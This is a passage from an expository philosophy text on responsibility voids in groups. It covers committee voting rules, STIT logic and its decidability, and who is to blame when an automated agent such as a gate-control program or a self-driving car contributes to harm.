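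The second half of the argument leads to a harsh judgement of a member who thought only of herself but voted exactly as a cooperative member would have. Her reasoning was faulty, but better reasoning would not have changed her vote. Duijf's account still gives grounds for criticising her, but less clearly for blaming her for the outcome.

In cooperative situations, the members do use participatory reasoning. Duijf assumes that they know what kind of situation they are in and what the group wants, but they can still be wrong about the world or about each other.

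His example of being wrong about the world is a tenure committee of two academics, here called Petra and Otto. A decision requires both votes, and they cannot discuss the case beforehand. They ought to both vote yes if the candidate is an excellent researcher and both vote no if he isn't. He is excellent. Petra believes this and votes yes, but Otto doesn't and votes no, so the committee reaches no decision and the candidate doesn't get tenure. Both asked what the committee should do and then did their part. If Otto didn't bother to read the CV, he is to blame. If he read it carefully and had good reasons for his doubts, he has an excuse. Petra made no mistake, so if Otto is excused and the committee is still responsible, the case is a responsibility void.

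Duijf takes an expert's judgement to be generally justified, even when it is wrong, and a layperson's not to be. This has the awkward consequence that a void is possible when a committee of experts gets a decision wrong, but laypeople who make the same mistake are individually to blame.

Duijf illustrates the other kind of error with an example adapted from Sugden. Clarice has the ball, an opponent is closing in, and her teammate Devin can run left or right. They have no time to communicate, and either side is equally good as long as both choose the same one. Clarice passes left because she expects Devin to run there, but Devin runs right because he expects the pass there, and their team loses the match. Each can complain that the other should have predicted their choice or acted as they expected. In the tenure case, the candidate's actual record shows whose belief was false. Here, Clarice's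 expectation is no better or worse than Devin's, so there is nobody to single out for blame.

A lost match is hardly a moral wrong, but Angela and Bob's rescue has the same structure, and there a man drowns.

This kind of void disappears if the players have agreed on a side beforehand, because whoever breaks the agreement is then to blame. If they can't communicate, a focal point may have the same effect. This is the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out, so that each person expects the other to choose it. Duijf suggests that in Sweden the right might stand out. If it does, a player who expected the other to choose the left made an unreasonable mistake and is to blame. Duijf doesn't claim that an agreement or a focal point is always available. Neither helps in Otto's case, because his mistake was about the candidate, not about Petra.

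Duijf says that both examples assume the group is responsible. His later condition about know-how gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Clarice and Devin have no common knowledge of who should do what, so they do not collectively know how to complete the pass. If ignorance excuses groups as it excuses individuals, then neither the pair nor its members are to blame. The tenure committee raises a similar difficulty, since its two members could not pool what they knew. Anyone who wants to defend these cases as responsibility voids has to explain why a group should answer for an error that every member was justified in making.

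Philosophers such as Philip Pettit and David Copp have used voids to argue for holding corporate bodies responsible in their own right. On Duijf's analysis, that argument works only where the members' false beliefs were justified. The prospect of a void may also be a reason to require better evidence before calling a belief justified, which would leave fewer voids.

### Groups that are not agents

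The claim that competition leaves no voids depends on the assumption that a group is not responsible if it is not an agent. Niels de Haan argues that such groups can be collectively responsible. If he is right, people who are each justified in reasoning individually could together cause a disaster and be collectively responsible for it, although none of them was at fault.

Giubilini and Levy (2018), in *What in the world is collective responsibility?*, give Duijf some support. They consider several candidates for collective responsibility, including organised groups, groups with bonds of solidarity and random collections of people, and conclude that only people engaged in joint action qualify. People who are justifiably competing do not normally act jointly, so on this view they leave no void.

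Even if de Haan is right, Duijf has a reply in many cases. Suppose Angela and Bob's rescue failed because each thought only about their own choice. Anyone who blames the pair presumably thinks they ought to have acted together. If so, neither was justified in reasoning individually, and Duijf can blame both for doing so.

The reply fails if they had good reason to think there was nothing they could do together. Suppose each reasonably but wrongly believes that the other hasn't noticed the man and is out of earshot. Neither can save him alone, so each runs for help in a different direction, and he drowns. Both were justified in reasoning individually, and neither is to blame. If a pair that is not an agent can be responsible for his death, this is a void in a competitive situation, and like the others it comes from a justified false belief. Duijf allows for something close to this when he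 notes that new kinds of void may appear once members no longer know what situation they are in.

His first claim also depends on the definition of a void. The 2018 definition required the group to be responsible, so a disaster among blameless competitors was only a tragedy. The broader definition in his 2022 book drops that requirement, so the same disaster is a void.

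## Committees and groups that include machines

Duijf hoped his thesis would help people design better decision procedures. If some voting rules allow responsibility voids and others don't, a committee can choose its rules accordingly.

Much of this debate is about the discursive dilemma, which Philip Pettit used to argue that voids exist. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) describe a version in which a committee of three decides whether to invite a candidate to a job interview. The members vote on whether the candidate meets each of three criteria, not on the invitation itself, and the committee invites her if each criterion gets a majority.

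| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Reliable administrator? | Meets all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Member B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the three members thinks she fails at least one criterion, so none of them would invite her, but the committee does. Pettit holds that if the invitation turns out to be a mistake, no member is responsible for it. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees objected in 2011 that each member could have voted no on every criterion.

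Duijf and Van De Putte make this objection precise by ranking votes by dominance. The ranking works as it does for actions in the plan model, except that the only aim is to avoid a given decision. A member is responsible for a decision if the committee makes it and she had an alternative that dominates her vote. In the interview case, voting no on everything dominates every other vote. The committee can't invite the candidate unless at least two members say yes to something, so someone is always responsible if it does. This holds even if all three vote yes on everything, when no single member could have changed the result.

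Under this solution, a member may have to lie to avoid responsibility. Member A thinks the candidate is a good teacher but would have to deny it. Duijf and Van De Putte accept this, since a person's convictions have no special weight in their notion of responsibility. But someone who thinks that committee members must vote honestly won't count the lie as a real alternative, and then Pettit's void returns.

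### Which procedures rule out voids

Duijf and Van De Putte study committees of three or more members that vote on yes-or-no criteria and then apply a fixed rule to the results. Each member knows the rule but nothing about how the others will vote.

A criterion favours a decision if changing the committee's answer on it from no to yes can bring the decision about. It counts against the decision if changing the answer from yes to no can bring it about. A rule is atomistic for a decision if no criterion does both. It is monotonic for a decision if there is some set of answers for which changing the committee's answers to match, one criterion at a time, never overturns the decision. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that the two conditions are equivalent and that a procedure that satisfies them has no voids for that decision.

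Under an atomistic rule, each relevant criterion has a right answer for anyone who wants to avoid the decision. If every member gave the right answers, the committee would too, and it would decide otherwise. So if the committee does make the decision, at least one member gave a wrong answer.

The interview rule is atomistic, because a yes on any criterion can only help the candidate. Their example of a rule that isn't atomistic involves three experts voting on a farm policy. The experts answer whether it would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs a surplus. The policy is worth adopting only if it creates no inequality and the answers to the other two questions match. If there is no inequality, the rule looks like this:

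| | The country needs a surplus | The country needs no surplus |
|---|---|---|
| The policy produces a surplus | adopt | reject |
| The policy produces no surplus | reject | adopt |

Suppose all three experts answer that the policy creates no inequality and produces a surplus the country doesn't need. The committee rejects it. One expert might have tried to prevent this by denying that there would be a surplus. But if her colleagues had both said a surplus was needed and had disagreed about whether the policy would produce one, that denial would have led to rejection, while her actual vote would have led to adoption. Saying that the country needs a surplus could backfire similarly. No alternative dominates her vote or either colleague's, so nobody is responsible for the rejection. The table has the same pattern as Angela and Bob's first rescue, where success depended on two choices matching.

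The farm procedure has no responsibility voids for adoption. An expert can always prevent adoption by reporting inequality, so if the committee adopts the policy, someone failed to do this and is responsible. Designers may care about one kind of decision more than another. A hiring committee, for example, may think it worse to turn away a good candidate than to interview a weak one.

In another example, a committee invites candidates who meet all three criteria, rejects those who meet none, and postpones its decision on the rest until it has discussed them at a meeting. An extra yes may move a candidate either into the discussion or out of it. No vote is therefore better than another at keeping her out of the discussion, and nobody is ever responsible for the decision to discuss her.

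Some rules that aren't atomistic also exclude voids. A rule excludes them exactly when every undominated vote for avoiding a decision would lead to a different decision if it were the committee's collective answer. If the committee settles each criterion by simple majority, excluding voids also ensures that a majority of the members is responsible whenever the committee makes the decision.

These results don't cover committees of two, such as Petra and Otto's tenure committee, or criteria that a single vote can settle. The member they identify could have voted differently but may still have an excuse. So a committee with a void-free procedure can make a mistake for which no one is to blame, if its members had good reasons for their false beliefs.

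In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees ask whether the same people are responsible for every feature of an outcome. Responsibility fragments when different people are responsible for different features. They prove that, for a large class of procedures, the only way to exclude voids without allowing fragmentation is to have a dictator, someone who can force any possible outcome.

In their example, a department chooses between a female social choice theorist, a male social choice theorist and a male econometrician. Each gets one vote, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of the male theorist. The member who voted for the woman is responsible for the hiring of a theorist, because a vote for the econometrician would have made that less likely, but not for the hiring of a man. The econometrician's supporter is responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a theorist. Only the chair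 is responsible for both. This division seems fair, but it means that excluding responsibility voids doesn't ensure that anyone except the chair is responsible for the appointment as a whole.

### Guaranteeing an outcome and being able to prevent it

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, intend their analysis to apply to groups of people and AI systems. They use a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible for a harm only if she had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A responsibility gap arises when a harm occurs and nobody had such an action. Jiang and Naumov use "gap" and "void" interchangeably, although writers on AI usually reserve "gap" for harms to which a machine contributes.

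They illustrate the difference this makes with clemency for a prisoner on death row, which in many US states requires both a board and the governor to agree.

| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
|---|---|---|
| Board refuses | the prisoner dies | the prisoner dies |
| Board supports | the prisoner dies | the prisoner lives |

Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later proves the prisoner innocent. Each refusal was enough to guarantee his death, so in the STIT sense both saw to it that he died. But neither could have guaranteed his survival, because the other might still have refused, so neither is responsible by Jiang and Naumov's test.

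Ann and Bas's sluice gate is the reverse case. Neither guaranteed the flood, but either could have prevented it by leaving the key alone. Duijf and Van De Putte's test, applied to both examples, gives a third set of verdicts:

| | Who guaranteed the harm? | Who could have guaranteed its prevention? | Who had an alternative that dominates for avoiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and governor both refuse | both | neither | both |
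| Ann and Bas both turn their keys | neither | both | both |

So whether the clemency procedure has a gap depends on the definition of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov's definition can also pick out someone who did nothing wrong, because it tests for control over an outcome rather than fault. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry too heavy to stop in time crashed into his car. The uncle is responsible under their definition because he could have avoided the collision by driving on. The lorry driver isn't, because he could not have avoided it.

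Making people act in turn can close a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman and two men, in which at least one man must wear the same colour as the woman. If they choose costumes independently and all pick different colours, none of them could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. But taking turns doesn't close the gap in the clemency case. If the board goes first and refuses, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board could not have saved him without the governor.

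In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) offer a remedy for such cases. If the board had supported clemency, the governor would have made the decision, and he would have been responsible if he had refused. The board is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which they call second-order responsibility. If a gap remains, there may be third-order responsibility, and so on. They prove that with $n$ agents, each acting once, someone is always responsible at order $n$ or lower. But high orders seem far from ordinary blame, and the person responsible at the tenth order may have had little to do with the harm.

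### Checking responsibility by computer

REINS aimed to develop software that could do this kind of analysis for self-driving cars, medical robots and automated traders, because people who delegate tasks to such systems may lose track of their own liabilities. The project plan on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, was to write statements about responsibility in a logic and translate them into related logics that already had good tools. These tools included model checkers, which test whether a statement is true in a given model, and theorem provers, which test whether it follows from the axioms.

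The logic limits what theorem provers can do. In *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) proved that group STIT is undecidable with three or more agents. Their proof translates a logic already known to be undecidable into statements about the whole population and about groups that leave out exactly one agent. They also proved that no finite list of axioms captures group STIT. STIT for individuals is decidable, though deciding it is very hard with two or more agents.

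Group STIT is undecidable in general, but Grossi and colleagues show that it becomes decidable if, of any two groups in a statement, one contains the other. Under this restriction, a statement can refer to Ann, to Ann and Bas together, and to the whole town, but it cannot compare Ann with Bas, as someone assigning blame would want to do. Undecidability is also less of an obstacle to model checking, since a program with a finite model of one accident can go through the histories in it.

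Even then, checking a procedure for gaps may be too hard for a computer. In Jiang and Naumov's setting, a procedure has no gap if for every harmful combination of actions there is an agent with an alternative that would have prevented the harm for every combination of later actions. These three nested conditions ("for every", "there is", "for every") place the problem in a class called $\Pi_3$. Jiang and Naumov prove that it is complete for that class, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in it. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to have no efficient algorithm. Checking whether order $d$ of responsibility is enough to close every gap is complete for $\Pi_{2d+1}$, so each further order adds two more nested conditions.

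These results assume that the procedure is described compactly, as a logical formula. A program given the full tree of possible choices can check it for gaps in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of agents. This growth hardly matters for a committee of five, but it could matter for a large network of software agents.

A designer may also avoid the problem by changing who controls what. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) describe a company that lets one AI agent decide where six factories dump their waste. Because AI agents can be unreliable, Mohsen and Naumov divide the factories between two agents so that each could have prevented any harm that occurs. If one agent malfunctions, the other can still protect the lakes. Their algorithm finds such a division, if one exists, in polynomial time, though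 the time is again measured against the size of a written-out map of all the choices.

According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, REINS produced several STIT logics for representing responsibility and left the programming to future work. The project proposed examining the mechanisms by which a system forms intentions and tracing responsibility for a bad outcome back through them to the designers. It also proposed giving machines moral rules that allow exceptions, with priorities that change in response to people's moral feedback.

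The proposal for tracing responsibility assumes symbolic programming, in which people write explicit rules that others can inspect. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose behaviour comes mostly from training. No one wrote the part that forms their intentions, if they have any, so an investigator can't simply read it. She can still ask what the developers trained the system to do, how they tested it and what they knew about its failures.

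REINS also said that warnings of AI taking over or eliminating human life "have no ground" and vastly overestimate what AI "is and will be capable of". It said the real danger was that people who overestimate machines would hand them responsibilities they can't handle.

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so REINS's estimate of AI's future capabilities looks too low. Its dismissal of takeover warnings relied on that estimate and is much weaker without it. The worry about delegation applies to capable machines too, because people have more reason to delegate to a capable agent and may supervise it less, even if it still makes serious mistakes.

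### When a machine breaks the plan

The theorem about group plans shows where the difficulty lies in a mixed group. Suppose, in an example not taken from the literature, that a control program now operates Bas's gate above the farmer's field. The plan is for Ann to open her gate fully and the program to keep its gate shut, which would give the crop its two units of water. Ann does her part, but the program opens its gate fully, and the field floods.

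The plan was a good one, so the theorem implies that some member did not do its part, and that member is the program. The theorem applies to machines as well as people because it concerns only the actions that members perform. But blame requires more than failing to do one's part in a plan, and a program of this kind isn't a moral agent, so it can't be blamed even though the failure was its own.

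Other people may still be at fault. Ann may have seen the program malfunction before and relied on it anyway, or its developer may have neglected to test it. The plan model can't represent the developer's fault, because it covers obligations at a single moment and she wrote the program long before the flood. If Ann and the developer were both careful, perhaps nobody is to blame.

Some philosophers would call that a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that there are no such gaps. Hindriks had earlier defended collective obligations with Tamminga, and here he and Veluwenkamp compare machines with organisations. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is reason to blame someone, and that there can be reason to do something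 only if it can be done. A gap would therefore require blame to be both possible and impossible.

They also explain why there seem to be gaps. Sometimes the harm was an accident and blame isn't fitting. In other cases people overlook the "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who may be indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is for having got into the car. This answers Pettit's worry that people could use organisations as a loophole to escape blame, since anyone who sets up an artificial agent for that purpose is to blame for doing so.

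One reply is that a person who opened the gate would have been to blame, so some blame is missing when a machine opens it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child causes an accident.

Their account seems right about the flood, where either someone was careless or it was an accident. But their argument that gaps are incoherent depends on the condition that blame is fitting. Duijf's broader 2022 definition of a void has no such condition, so a flood that was nobody's fault satisfies it. Voids in this sense exist, but many may be no more puzzling than other accidents.

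According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, a control gap matters more in practice. A control gap occurs when an agent's control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. Such an agent exposes others to unacceptable risk, and its enablers have a duty to correct this. The advantage for the farmer is that this duty applies before the field floods.

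Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. In an "epistemic responsibility gap", it is hard to find out who is to blame. In a "control misalignment", control lies with the wrong agents or is too weak. The split is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Keeping records of what the program did would help identify a careless developer but wouldn't stop the program from opening the gate.

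Another approach is to divide responsibility among the agents by degree. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They would therefore still have crashed with probability $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, which leaves 0.88 to divide between them.

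Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a total according to what each participant adds. If only the first car fails to brake, the probability of a crash rises from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If the second car also fails to brake, the first car's failure raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. The first car's share is the average of these two increases, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it was more likely to be able to stop.

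The shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, so none of it goes unassigned. But Mu and Najib measure causal responsibility and don't claim to have formalised moral responsibility. Their method assigns a car a share of 0.64, and it doesn't determine whether the owner, the manufacturer or nobody should answer for that share.
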